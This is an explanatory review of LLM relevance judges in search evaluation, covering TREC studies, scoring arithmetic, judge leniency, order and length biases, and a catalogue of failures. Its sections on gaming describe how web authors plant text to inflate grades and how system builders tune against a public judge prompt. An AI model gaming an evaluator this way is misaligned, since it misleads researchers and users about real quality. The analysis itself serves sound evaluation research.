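# Gaming and Manipulation of LLM Relevance Judges in Retrieval Evaluation

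## How language models grade search results

Retrieval evaluation measures how well search systems find what people are looking for. A retrieval system takes a query and returns a ranked list of documents, and its score depends on how relevant those documents are to the query. For most of the field's history, people judged relevance one document at a time. Large language models (LLMs) now do much of this judging. A researcher gives the model a query, a document and written instructions, and the model returns a relevance grade. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge.

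Machine grades cost far less than human ones, and in some experiments they matched human grades about as well as two people's grades match each other. But a web author can plant text that raises a document's grade without making it more useful, and a developer can build a system around what the judge grades highly instead of what searchers want. The harm depends on how grades are converted into scores and how closely people have checked the grades.

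### Test collections and the cost of grading

Academic retrieval research mostly follows the Cranfield paradigm, which *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) describes as the standard method since the 1960s. The method requires a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and grades that record how relevant particular documents are to particular queries. Anyone can then use the collection to score a new system without recruiting people to grade its results.

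Documents and queries are easy to get. Researchers can crawl the web or use an existing newspaper archive, and they can write queries themselves or draw them from a search engine's logs. Grades are harder to get because people have to read the documents. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a standard procedure for collecting them. The organisers release the documents and queries, and participating teams send back runs, each containing one system's ranked results for all the queries. The organisers then merge the top documents from many runs into a pool, which trained assessors grade. Documents outside the pool usually count as non-relevant because nobody has graded them.

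Pooling limits how many documents people must grade, but the number is still large. The label counts in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) add up to 311,410 human grades for the 250 queries in TREC's 2004 Robust track, 94% of them "not relevant". At a minute per document, grading would take about 5,200 hours, nearly all of it spent on irrelevant documents.

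Researchers use LLM judges because other ways to reduce the cost of grading have drawbacks. Crowd workers cost less than trained assessors but make more mistakes, and clicks cost almost nothing to collect but have their own biases, as Rahmani and colleagues note. Other methods reduce the number of documents to grade, but according to *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026), they still need human grades and struggle with collections that are very large or keep changing.

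### The grading scale and one judging prompt

NIST's assessors graded short passages on a four-point scale in TREC's Deep Learning tracks from 2019 to 2023, and much of the later work on LLM judges uses the same scale. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Grade | Name | Meaning | Example for "how long to hard-boil an egg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant | Nothing to do with the query | A passage on car batteries |
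| 1 | Related | On the subject, but without an answer | A passage on the protein in boiled eggs |
| 2 | Highly relevant | Some answer, unclear or buried in other material | A breakfast memoir that mentions ten minutes in passing |
| 3 | Perfectly relevant | Devoted to the query, with the exact answer | "Simmer for ten minutes, then cool in iced water" |

The difference between 1 and 2 matters most because when researchers reduce the scale to two values, they count 0 and 1 as non-relevant and 2 and 3 as relevant.

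UMBRELA is a widely used LLM judge with public code. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) built it as an open reproduction of the judge that Thomas and colleagues had described for Microsoft's Bing search engine, because the Bing work had come without reusable software. It consists of a single prompt given to a general-purpose model, originally OpenAI's GPT-4o, at temperature zero, which makes the model pick its most likely output.

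The prompt opens with the four definitions, worded almost as they were for the assessors. An extra instruction covers doubtful cases: 1 if the passage is only somewhat related to the topic, 2 if it has something very important on the topic plus extra material, and 3 if it "only and entirely refers to the topic". The query and the passage follow, and then a list of steps. The model is to consider the intent behind the search, measure how well the passage matches a likely intent, measure how trustworthy the passage is, weigh these, and choose a whole number. The last lines ask for only the final score, without reasoning, so that a program can collect thousands of grades.

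A passage that stays on topic throughout but never answers the query earns a 1 under the definitions, but it could earn a 3 under the extra instruction. In the TREC experiments, Bing's best prompt, from Thomas and colleagues, included a description of what the searcher wanted and a narrative of what should count as relevant. The model also wrote down scores for match and trustworthiness before the overall score. UMBRELA gives the model only the query and the passage, and the model writes only the overall score.

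### From grades to a system's score

The usual way to turn grades into a score is nDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain. Each document contributes its grade divided by a discount that grows with its rank, so that a good document counts for more near the top. With linear gains, where the gain is simply the grade, the sum over the ranked list is

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

where gᵢ is the grade of the document at rank i. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible ordering of the graded documents gives a number between 0 and 1. A suffix such as nDCG@10 means that only the first ten ranks count.

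Suppose a system returns three documents with true grades 0, 3 and 2, in that order, and no other documents are relevant. An LLM judge grades the second and third correctly but gives the first a 3.

| | True grade | Contribution | Judge's grade | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 (divide by 1) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Rank 2 (divide by 1.58) | 3 | 1.89 | 3 | 1.89 |
| Rank 3 (divide by 2) | 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 |
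| DCG | | 2.89 | | 5.89 |
| Best possible DCG | | 4.26 | | 5.89 |
| nDCG | | 0.68 | | 1.00 |

One wrong grade turns a mediocre score into a perfect one. It adds three points to the system's sum and also changes the ideal ordering, because evaluators compute the ideal from the same grades. With a milder error, such as giving the first document a 1, the score would have been 0.82.

A run's overall score is the average over all queries, so a large change on one query has little effect. In a track with 43 queries, such as Deep Learning 2019, raising one query's score from 0.68 to 1.00 raises the run's average by less than 0.01.

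### Agreement on documents and agreement on systems

Researchers test an LLM judge by comparing it with people, and they do this at two levels that can give very different impressions.

Cohen's kappa compares two graders document by document. Raw agreement flatters them when one grade dominates, as "non-relevant" does in most pools, because two graders who nearly always answer "non-relevant" will often coincide by luck. Kappa removes the luck:

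κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of documents on which they agree and pₑ the share on which chance would make them agree, given how often each of them uses each grade. Take two graders who each call 20 of 100 documents relevant and who agree on 80 of the 100. Chance alone would produce 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. An agreement rate of 80% is less impressive than it sounds.

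Kendall's tau ignores individual documents and compares two rankings of the same systems, one from human grades and one from machine grades. It looks at every pair of systems. If C pairs stand in the same order in both rankings and D pairs stand in opposite orders, then, when there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

C + D is then the total number of pairs, so the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2. A τ of 0.90 means that 5% of the pairs are reversed. Every pair counts equally, whether it involves the two best systems or the two worst.

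### What the first experiments found

An early discussion paper, *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), set out the case for and against machine grading. Its experiments used GPT-3.5 and YouChat with simple prompts and reached a kappa of only 0.26 to 0.40 on the two-value scale.

Thomas and colleagues got better results with an in-house version of GPT-4 and much more work on the prompt. They took 3,000 query–document pairs from the 2004 Robust track, 1,000 from each of its three human grades, and tried 32 prompts made by switching five features on and off. Kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. The feature that helped was asking for scores on topicality and trustworthiness before the overall score, which raised kappa by 0.21 on average. Asking the model to simulate five judges lowered kappa by 0.13, and telling it that it was a search quality rater lowered it slightly.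 They then rewrote the best prompt in 42 ways that seemed to mean the same thing. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 across these versions, and nothing in the wording predicted which would do well.

For comparison, they computed a kappa of 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors from an older TREC study, and cited 0.24 to 0.52 for crowd workers. On those numbers, a well-chosen prompt agrees with a human assessor as well as a second person does. The comparison is rough because kappa depends on how common each grade is, and a sample with equal numbers of each human grade is very different from a pool in which 94% of the documents are non-relevant.

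Their other experiment provides stronger evidence but is harder to check, because the data and the winning prompt are private. At Bing, they had about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher had marked one as better than the other. They tested all graders on agreement with the searcher, which put the model and the human graders on equal terms. Compared with typical crowd workers, GPT-4 was 28% more accurate at a twentieth of the cost, while Microsoft employees were 24% more accurate at eight times the cost.

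In UMBRELA, Upadhyay and colleagues used GPT-4o to regrade the passages of the five Deep Learning tracks. Kappa between the model's grades and the human grades was 0.31 to 0.37 on the four-grade scale and 0.42 to 0.50 on the two-value scale. The model reproduced roughly 75% of the human 0s, but only about half of the 1s, 30% of the 2s and 45% of the 3s. Yet the two sets of grades ranked the submitted runs similarly by nDCG@10, with a tau between 0.87 and 0.94.

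Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes by the human assessors. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", one assessor gave a 3 to a passage about the stripes of the Thai flag. UMBRELA gave it a 0, which seems more accurate.

Weak agreement on documents can coexist with strong agreement on systems because errors that affect all systems equally raise or lower every score without changing the order. Shared evaluations also attract systems of very different quality, and many of the gaps between them are too large for random errors to erase. In *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) ran the UMBRELA prompt on smaller models, down to FLAN-T5-large with 783 million parameters. On the 2023 track, kappa on the four grades is 0.308 for GPT-4o and 0.062 for FLAN-T5-large, which is barely better than chance, while tau for the system ranking falls only from 0.911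 to 0.868.

The comparison between those two figures is slightly less precise than it looks, because Farzi and Dietz copied the GPT-4o values from the original paper, which covered 82 queries, and ran the other models on a sample of 25. On the 2020 track, where both used the same 54 queries, the small model did worse, with tau dropping from 0.943 to 0.717 and the share of reversed pairs rising from about 3% to about 14%. A poor judge can still produce a respectable ranking, though not reliably, and a high tau alone is weak evidence that the underlying grades are right.

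Other designs have not clearly improved on the single prompt. The 2024 LLMJudge challenge collected 42 sets of machine grades for the same 4,423 query–passage pairs, some from ensembles and some from models fine-tuned on human grades. Rahmani and colleagues report that many of these sets preserved the ranking of systems but differed in how high their grades were overall. In *TRUE*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) had OpenAI's o1 derive a written rubric from human-graded examples and Llama models apply it, so that a person could audit the grades. With Llama 3.3 70B on the LLMJudge data, the rubric reached a tau of 0.845, against 0.946 for the UMBRELA prompt. With the smaller Llama 3 8B, it beat UMBRELA on the 2019 track but scored far below it on the LLMJudge data.

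### The TREC 2024 study

Apart from the private comparison at Bing, these experiments regraded old collections, which may have been in the models' training data. Another study tested automatic grading during a live evaluation, the TREC 2024 Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Track. In RAG, a system retrieves documents and a language model writes an answer from them; the study covered only the retrieval. The track's organisers, who included the makers of UMBRELA, worked with NIST to score 77 retrieval runs. UMBRELA graded the results for 301 queries. For 27 queries, NIST assessors also graded the pool entirely by hand. The study compared fully manual grading, fully automatic grading, and two procedures in which assessors worked with the model's help.

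The ranking of runs from UMBRELA's grades had a tau of 0.89 with the ranking from the manual grades. By the formula above, and ignoring ties, the two rankings put 5.5% of pairs in opposite orders, or about 160 of the 2,926 pairs that 77 runs make. Thomas and colleagues cite a tau of 0.94 between rankings from different human assessors, on older data with fewer runs, as a rough ceiling on agreement.

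Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) concluded in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* that UMBRELA's grades "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring run effectiveness. They also found that the model's help did not bring assisted grades closer to manual ones, and that assessors applied the criteria more strictly than UMBRELA did. The abstract that NIST lists under 2025 makes the same claims as the November 2024 preprint and also presents the work as validating LLMs for academic TREC-style evaluations. Clarke and Dietz (2024) rejected the conclusion within weeks of the preprint, in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can’t Replace Human Relevance Assessment*.

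The claim is narrower than the word "replace" implies. It covers runs, with scores averaged over queries, from systems built before machine grading was the established way to score the track. It does little to establish whether a particular document's grade is correct, or what happens once developers know which judge will score their systems.

### Where LLM judges are in use in 2026

Microsoft's account is still the most detailed first-hand one from industry. Thomas and colleagues wrote that Bing had relied on LLM grades, alongside expert human labellers, for most of its offline metrics since late 2022, and that trained assessors regraded a sample every week. They also reported that Bing had retrained parts of its ranking system on the LLM grades, for a gain they put at about six months of ordinary improvement. Their account dates from 2023 and 2024 and concerns GPT-4, so it is evidence of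 early adoption, not of how Bing works today.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the track's organisers replaced short queries with narratives of two or three sentences and broke each narrative into simpler parts. The grading scale grew to five points. A passage that covers one part earns a 2, two or three parts a 3, and four or more a 4. GPT-4.1 drafted the parts and human annotators corrected them. The NIST assessors and the LLM judges then graded passages using the same list, so the human grades of 2025 are not wholly independent of a language model.

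Twelve groups submitted 46 retrieval runs. Human assessors had time to cover only 22 of the 105 narratives, and only each group's three highest-priority runs. An ensemble of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS also graded the results, using an UMBRELA-style prompt. NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* (2025) list one of the organisers' sets of grades as a majority vote over UMBRELA variants. The organisers call the automatic grades a "reliable run-level surrogate" for manual ones, though they report more scatter on individual narratives. The same two runs lead under both human and machine grades, but the run ranked fourth by human grades is eighth by machine grades.

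The 2025 track also invited teams to submit grades instead of search results. It received 36 such runs, and the best agreed with the assessors at a kappa of 0.30 to 0.34. GPT-4o had about the same agreement on the Deep Learning tracks, although the 2025 track's five-point scale and longer queries make it a different and probably harder test.

Some evaluations still use human graders. In TREC's 2025 RAGTIME track, where systems write reports from documents in several languages, assessors for each language read every document in the pool, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026). In *SynDL*, Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead used LLM grades to build a test collection larger than human assessors could practically label.

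The RAG Track ran again in 2026, and one competing system named the judge, UMBRELA, in its own prompts. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) reproduces these prompts, including one that instructs the model to act as a strict "UMBRELA listwise reranker" and put the passages in order.

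## When a wrong grade changes who wins

A team that names the judge in its own prompts may score better because its system finds better documents, or because more of the judge's mistakes favour the documents the system returns. Many grading mistakes don't distort a comparison between systems, so it is important to know which ones do.

### Four kinds of error

Random grading errors do not depend on which system returned the document. If a judge misreads one document in ten, sometimes grading too generously and sometimes too strictly, its individual grades are unreliable, but the errors affect every system alike.

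A uniformly lenient judge overrates documents at the same rate for every system. Overrating is common. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports it across several open-weight models.

Differential error is an error rate that differs between the systems being compared. For example, one system may return more of the kind of document that the judge overrates, which inflates its score relative to the others.

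Gaming is the deliberate exploitation of differential error, meaning grading error that favors some systems over others. The same distortion can arise unintentionally, so scores alone cannot show that a system's builder tried to fool the judge.

### The arithmetic of a reversed result

The simplest score to work with is precision, the share of a system's returned documents that are relevant. Let p be the true precision, t the share of relevant documents that the judge grades relevant, and f the share of non-relevant documents that it grades relevant. Then

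measured precision = p × t + (1 − p) × f.

The first term counts the relevant documents that the judge marks relevant, and the second counts its false positives. *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues, 2018) derives the formula to account for mistakes by the paid annotators who graded eBay's search results. An in-house expert regraded 143 of those results and found 59 relevant and 84 non-relevant. The annotators had marked 43 of the 59 and 17 of the 84 as relevant, so t is about 0.73 and f is about 0.20. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to LLM judges.

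Take two invented systems. A has a true precision of 0.60 and B has 0.50, so A is better.

| System | True precision | t | f | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62 |
| B, same error rates as A | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 |
| B, with non-relevant documents the judge likes | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 |

If the judge has the same error rates for both systems, A still wins, but by 7 points instead of 10. If f, the share of useless documents the judge passes, rises for B alone, the systems tie at 0.34 and B wins by 3 points at 0.4. An average page of ten results from B has five useless documents, so the judge reverses the result by passing two of them instead of one.

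Agreement with people changes much less. Averaged over the two systems, it falls from 85.5% to 80.5%, and kappa falls from about 0.70 to 0.60. Both kappa values are above the 0.52 that *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* cites from Cormack and colleagues for agreement between two sets of human grades. The comparison is rough, but a judge with these error rates would probably pass the usual check against human agreement, and it would still rank the wrong system first.

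### What shared errors do

When t and f are the same for both systems, the formula gives

measured gap = true gap × (t − f).

In the example, the expected gap is 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.07. As long as t is larger than f, the better system has the higher expected score. Random error and uniform leniency both fit this case. A judge that flips one label in ten at random has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so it keeps 80% of the gap. A judge that never misses a relevant document but passes 30% of the others keeps 70%. If t equals f, the judge's labels don't depend on relevance, and the expected gap is zero.

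Even a judge that is equally lenient with every system changes their scores by different amounts. Lee and colleagues show that raw scores are too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. The crossing point, where the raw score is correct, depends on the two error rates. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, it is a true precision of two thirds. System B gains 5 points, while a system with a true precision of 0.80 scores 0.76 and loses 4 points.

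A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* reports how many pairs of runs a significance test could separate in 2023 experiments with GPT-3.5. By mean average precision, which rewards placing relevant documents early, the test separated 72% of pairs with human grades and 65% with machine grades. By nDCG@10, it separated 74% and 69%. The machine grades made the test less sensitive but did not change which run came first. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and the size of the loss may not carry over to current judges.

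Lost sensitivity matters most to people choosing between a few good systems or between two versions of one. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) leaves open whether LLM judges can reliably tell such systems apart. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that systems swap places between human and LLM-based rankings especially among the top performers. Scores there are already close, so a small additional error can reverse the order.

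The effect of wrong grades also depends on the score. *NormasTCU* (2026) tested machine grades on a specialised collection in Brazilian Portuguese and found them usable for comparing systems by nDCG@10 or by the rank of the first relevant result, but inadequate for precision over the top ten. One possible reason is that relevant documents are often scarce in specialised fields. If p is only 0.10, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the formula gives a measured precision of 0.27, and two thirds of that comes from false positives. A small difference in f between two systems can then outweigh a real difference in how many relevant documents they return.

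### Differential error without intent

Epidemiologists have studied this problem since the 1950s as differential misclassification, in which a medical test's error rates differ between two groups and distort the comparison between them. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) applies their algebra to LLM evaluation. The bias in a group's score is the false positives it gains minus the relevant items it loses, or (1 − p) × f − p × (1 − t) in the notation above. The error in the comparison is the difference between the two groups' biases. The bias is +0.02 for A and +0.15 for B, which has the higher f, so A's true lead of 0.10 becomes a deficit of 0.03.

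Crayton's experiment compared prompts rather than search systems. Six language models answered questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists under six styles of prompt, and an automatic scorer marked the replies that made unsupported claims. On a balanced sample of 288 replies, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one figure, with 1 as perfect), but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. In a separate set of 300 matched cases, a prompt expressing certainty raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels, with an interval that included zero.

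The reference labels came from another language model, not people, and a sample of 288 is too small to rule out chance as the cause of the spread in false-positive rates. The experiment is still decent evidence that a good overall score can hide an inflated difference. It is no evidence that a good score can hide a reversed one, because none of the comparisons changed direction.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) comes closer to showing a reversal. Two LLM judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions with known answers. In biology, t − f for the judge Mistral Large was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In mathematics, the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points, but the raw marks put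 the less accurate model 4.6 points ahead. The experiment involved no attempt to influence the judge. The marks were for correctness, however, and relevance grades may behave differently.

Human graders have caused the same problem. Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, found that when some assessors make significant and systematic errors, averages change little but the ranking of systems can change a great deal. They simulated different types of assessors, and according to Goldberg and colleagues, the pessimists, who are slow to call anything relevant, gave the best results overall. That is plausible where most of the pool is non-relevant, because a small rise in f then creates more wrong grades than an equal fall in t.

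### Who can cause it, and what they gain

Web authors control only the words on their pages. An author who plants text to raise a page's grade (injection) gains nothing from an academic test collection. But Bing retrained parts of its ranking system on LLM grades, and when a commercial search engine does that, an inflated grade could eventually bring the page more visitors. The author doesn't choose which system benefits in the evaluation. If every system returns the page at a similar rank, they all receive the same undeserved credit and their order doesn't change. If only one returns it, that system gains even though its builders did nothing to inflate the grade.

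System builders have the most direct influence on f because they decide which documents fill the top ranks. They cannot change the official judge, but when its prompt is public, they can run a copy and move the documents it grades highly up their rankings. A better score may help them get a higher leaderboard rank, a publication or a product launch.

An evaluation's organisers choose the judge's model and prompt, and decide which results people will also grade. Publishing the prompt lets others reproduce the scores and criticise the wording. Reusing an existing prompt saves work and makes studies easier to compare. Both choices also let builders test their systems against the judge before submitting them, so organisers can make gaming easier without wanting a distorted result or gaining from one.

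Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* lists four conditions for reliable machine judging. Organisers can meet three of them by replacing one overall grade with narrow questions that a person can inspect, using human-made reference material that a model cannot guess, and repeating the human checks in every cycle. They cannot guarantee the fourth, that the judge and the system share no model family, prompts or training signals, because it depends on what teams submit.

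### Two hard cases

Someone who wants readers to find a page might give it the heading "How long to hard-boil an egg". If the page gives the time, a high grade is correct. If it covers only the history of egg timers, a person would give it a 1, but an LLM judge may well give it a 2 or 3. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* reports that LLM judges remain strongly influenced by matching words, above all by a direct copy of the query. The higher grade would be a false positive even though the page's author was not trying to game the judge.

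It can still change which system wins. Some systems rank pages by the words they share with the query, as the classic formula BM25 does, and others rank by similarity of meaning. A word-matching system will tend to return more pages of this kind, so its f will tend to be higher and the comparison will tend to favour it. The result would be the same if the author had copied the query into the heading to influence the judge, which would be gaming. A search company deciding whether to penalise the author has reason to care about the motive, but a researcher who wants to rank the systems correctly has to deal with the error either way.

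The other case is a ranker whose builders trained it in good faith on machine grades because human ones cost too much. Such a system may be a real improvement. Dietz cites experiments in which reordering existing runs with an LLM judge raised their scores under human grades. But the training also makes the ranker favor documents the judge grades highly, including non-relevant ones that it overrates. Suppose training raises system B's true precision from 0.50 to 0.55 and its f from 0.2 to 0.4. Its measured precision then rises from 0.55 to 0.675, a gain of 12.5 points, although true precision rose by only 5. B now scores above A, even though its true precision is still lower.

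This circularity produces differential error, but it is hard to call it gaming while the builders use the judge only to improve the system. If they know the score is inflated and still present it as proof of progress, they are exploiting the error. The system and its scores can be identical in both cases, so intent is a poor basis for detecting the problem. Human grades on the system's own results are a better one.

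### A catalogue of evaluation failures

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest list of ways in which machine judging can mislead. It covers 14 failures, or "tropes" (13 according to the introduction). The nine researchers, from universities and industry, write that they hold a range of views on machine judging. They identify three recurring patterns: circularity, loss of variety, and Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

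| Where it arises | Trope | What goes wrong | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Circularity | The judge's signal leaks into the system | Circularity |
| Evaluation | LLM-Eval as a Ranker | System and judge use the same procedure | Circularity |
| Evaluation | LLM Narcissism | The judge prefers text from its own model | Goodhart's law |
| Evaluation | Loss of Variety of Opinion | All the judges think alike | Loss of variety |
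| Meta-evaluation | Ignored Label Correlation | Agreement on systems hides disagreement on documents | Goodhart's law |
| Meta-evaluation | Old Systems | Researchers test the judge on outdated systems | Loss of variety |
| Meta-evaluation | LLM Evolution | The judge's model changes over time | None |
| System | Test Set Leak | The system's model has trained on the test collection | Goodhart's law |
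| System | Self-Training Collapse | Training on LLM output makes the system drift | Circularity |
| System | Goodhart's Overfitting | Builders train the system for the test | Goodhart's law |
| System | Adversarial Threats | Bad actors manipulate systems and evaluation | Goodhart's law |
| Human judges | Rubber-Stamp Effect | People trust machine grades blindly | Loss of variety |
| Human judges | Black-Box Labelling | People cannot easily interpret complex grades | None |
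| Human judges | Predictable Secrets | An LLM can guess the data that people supplied | Circularity |

The catalogue groups failures by where they arise, while the four kinds of error above are defined by how they affect the comparison and whether anyone exploits them, so the two sets of categories don't match one to one. LLM Narcissism is differential error that needs no intent. Adversarial Threats is the only entry that requires a bad actor, but Circularity, LLM-Eval as a Ranker and Goodhart's Overfitting can each happen either innocently or because a builder is gaming the evaluation. Random error and uniform leniency have no entries of their own.

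LLM Evolution causes differential error if organisers score one run with an old version of the model and another with a new version. Goldberg and colleagues describe the human equivalent, in which two runs with the same measured precision can differ in true precision if different assessors graded them and one assessor was more accurate.

Two of the system failures can occur even when every grade is correct. Self-Training Collapse makes the system worse, so p itself falls. A leaked test set can raise p on the test collection without raising it on new queries, and improving the judge would not reveal this.

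Ignored Label Correlation, Old Systems and the Rubber-Stamp Effect make the judge's errors harder to find without changing them. The Rubber-Stamp Effect undermines the formula most, because researchers estimate t and f by comparing machine grades with human ones. If assessors just accept the machine's grades, the estimates will be t = 1 and f = 0, however poor the judge is.

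## Leniency, length and writing style

LLM judges rate some non-relevant documents as relevant even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. The number varies by model and can change with the style of the documents and the wording of the prompt. Yu, Li and colleagues examined this most directly in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*. They had four open models grade passages from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks using versions of the UMBRELA prompt. The models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which was small even at the time of the experiments, so the error rates below may not hold for larger judges.

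### Grades that are too high

On the four-grade scale, 45% to 67% of the models' grades were higher than the human grades, and the average grade was 0.5 to 0.9 too high. The models rarely gave non-relevant passages a 3. Most of the inflation came from passages that people had graded 0 and the models graded 1 or 2. When the same models had to choose only between "relevant" and "non-relevant", they overrated 19% to 45% of passages.

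The figures for the four-grade scale make the judges look more lenient than they are, because most of the human grades are 0 and any error on a 0 is an overrating. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) reports that 0s make up about 55% of the 2019 grades and 68% of the 2020 grades in the same two collections. A judge that picked among the four grades at random would overrate about 55% of passages in 2019 and 62% in 2020.

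The two-value results say more, because they give estimates of f and t, the shares of non-relevant and relevant passages that the judge grades relevant. Yu and colleagues report the share of grades that were too high and the average error. On a two-value scale, the difference between them is the share that were too low. Dividing by the human shares gives these rates:

| Judge | Too high on the four-grade scale, 2019 / 2020 | f, 2019 / 2020 | t, 2019 / 2020 |
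|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% / 67% | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.86 / 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% / 51% | 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.59 / 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 54% / 55% | 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.72 / 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 47% / 45% | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.77 / 0.81 |

Gemma labels about half of the non-relevant passages as relevant. Llama does this far less often but misses four in ten relevant passages. If these rates were the same for every retrieval system, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (t − f) would be between 0.33 and 0.53. The measured difference in precision between two systems would then be about a third to a half of the true difference, and it would take many more queries to be sure which system is better.

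Larger models are lenient mainly in how often they give a grade of 1. In the experiments by Mohtadi and colleagues, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave a 0 to 47% of the 2019 passages, while the assessors gave it to 55%. In the TREC 2024 RAG collection, the shares were 21% and 37%. Almost all of GPT-4o's extra nonzero grades were 1s. It gave a 2 or 3 to 20% of the 2019 passages and 22% of the 2024 ones, against 27% and 32% for the assessors, so it was stricter than they were on the usual two-value scale, which counts only 2 and 3 as relevant. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* reports a similar pattern for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which often called non-relevant passages partly relevant but did not inflate the top grade.

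A 0 that becomes a 1 adds to nDCG but has no effect on precision computed from the two-value grades.

### Confidence and wrong grades

A language model computes a probability for every token it might write next, so the probability of the grade it writes is a natural measure of its confidence. If wrong grades had low confidence, organisers could accept the confident grades and send the rest to human assessors.

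In tests by Yu and colleagues, the judges' average confidence was almost the same for wrong grades as for right ones. Among passages the judge called relevant, the widest gap was Llama's on the 2020 data, where average confidence was 0.91 when the grade was right and 0.87 when it was wrong. On the 2019 data, Gemma's average confidence was very slightly higher for wrong grades (0.989) than for right ones (0.987). When the models graded directly on the two-value scale, average confidence exceeded 95% for both right and wrong grades.

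These averages are too close to make a simple cut-off attractive, but confidence may still carry some information. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models to report their confidence from 0 to 100 under eleven prompts, ten of which assigned a personality. They trained a classifier to predict the human grade from the eleven machine grades and eleven confidence figures. The classifier did better than the best single prompt, and removing the confidence figures made it worse. The method needs human grades for training (10% of the test collection in their experiment), so it reduces human grading but doesn't eliminate it.

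### Swapping two passages

Some evaluations show the judge two passages and ask which one better answers the query. Yu and colleagues sorted each query's passages into best, acceptable and unacceptable, sampled pairs whose two passages came from different groups, and showed the models every pair in both orders. The models had to pick one passage each time.

Reversing the order of the two passages changed the model's choice in 24% to 45% of pairs, which Yu and colleagues count as ties. The 24% is probably a misprint for 30%, because the outcomes in its row add up to only 94%, while those in the other rows add up to 100%. Even when one passage was among the best and the other was unacceptable, nearly a third of the choices changed. In about three quarters of all the pairs where the choice changed, the model's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders.

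Choices that stayed the same when the order was swapped matched the human preference much more often, 85% to 93% of the time. Running both orders and discarding contradictions therefore removes most of the bad comparisons, but it doubles the number of judgments and leaves a large share of the pairs undecided.

UMBRELA avoids order bias by grading one passage at a time. Newer models may also have less of it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no order bias in any of the five 2026 LLM judges it covers, but those judges were comparing chat answers, so the result may not hold for passages.

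### Longer and shorter versions of a passage

To test the effect of length, Yu and colleagues took passages from each grade a judge had assigned and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a shorter and a longer version of each passage. They then used Gemini, with no human review, to check whether each rewrite preserved the original meaning, and kept only those that passed.

All four judges tended to give the summaries lower grades than the originals. Expanding the passages raised grades that had started low but could lower those that had started high. Yu and colleagues conclude that the judges clearly prefer longer passages.

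The summaries support that conclusion better than the expansions do. Expansion raised the grades of the lowest-graded passages and lowered those of the highest-graded, but random variation in the judge's grades would do the same, because a 0 can only go up and a 3 can only go down. Random variation wouldn't lower grades generally, as summarising did. But a summary can keep a passage's main point and lose the detail that answers the query, and then the lower grade would be right. Human grades for the rewritten passages would show whether the judge's grades were right.

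Mohtadi and colleagues also tested summaries, comparing LLM grades of the summaries with human grades of the full documents. GPT-4o wrote summaries of about 80 or 120 tokens, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B graded them with the UMBRELA prompt. Summarising barely reduced the amount of text in the Deep Learning passages, which were already short. The 2024 RAG collection is a better test of length because its documents average about 363 tokens, and the 80-token summaries cut the total input by 42%.

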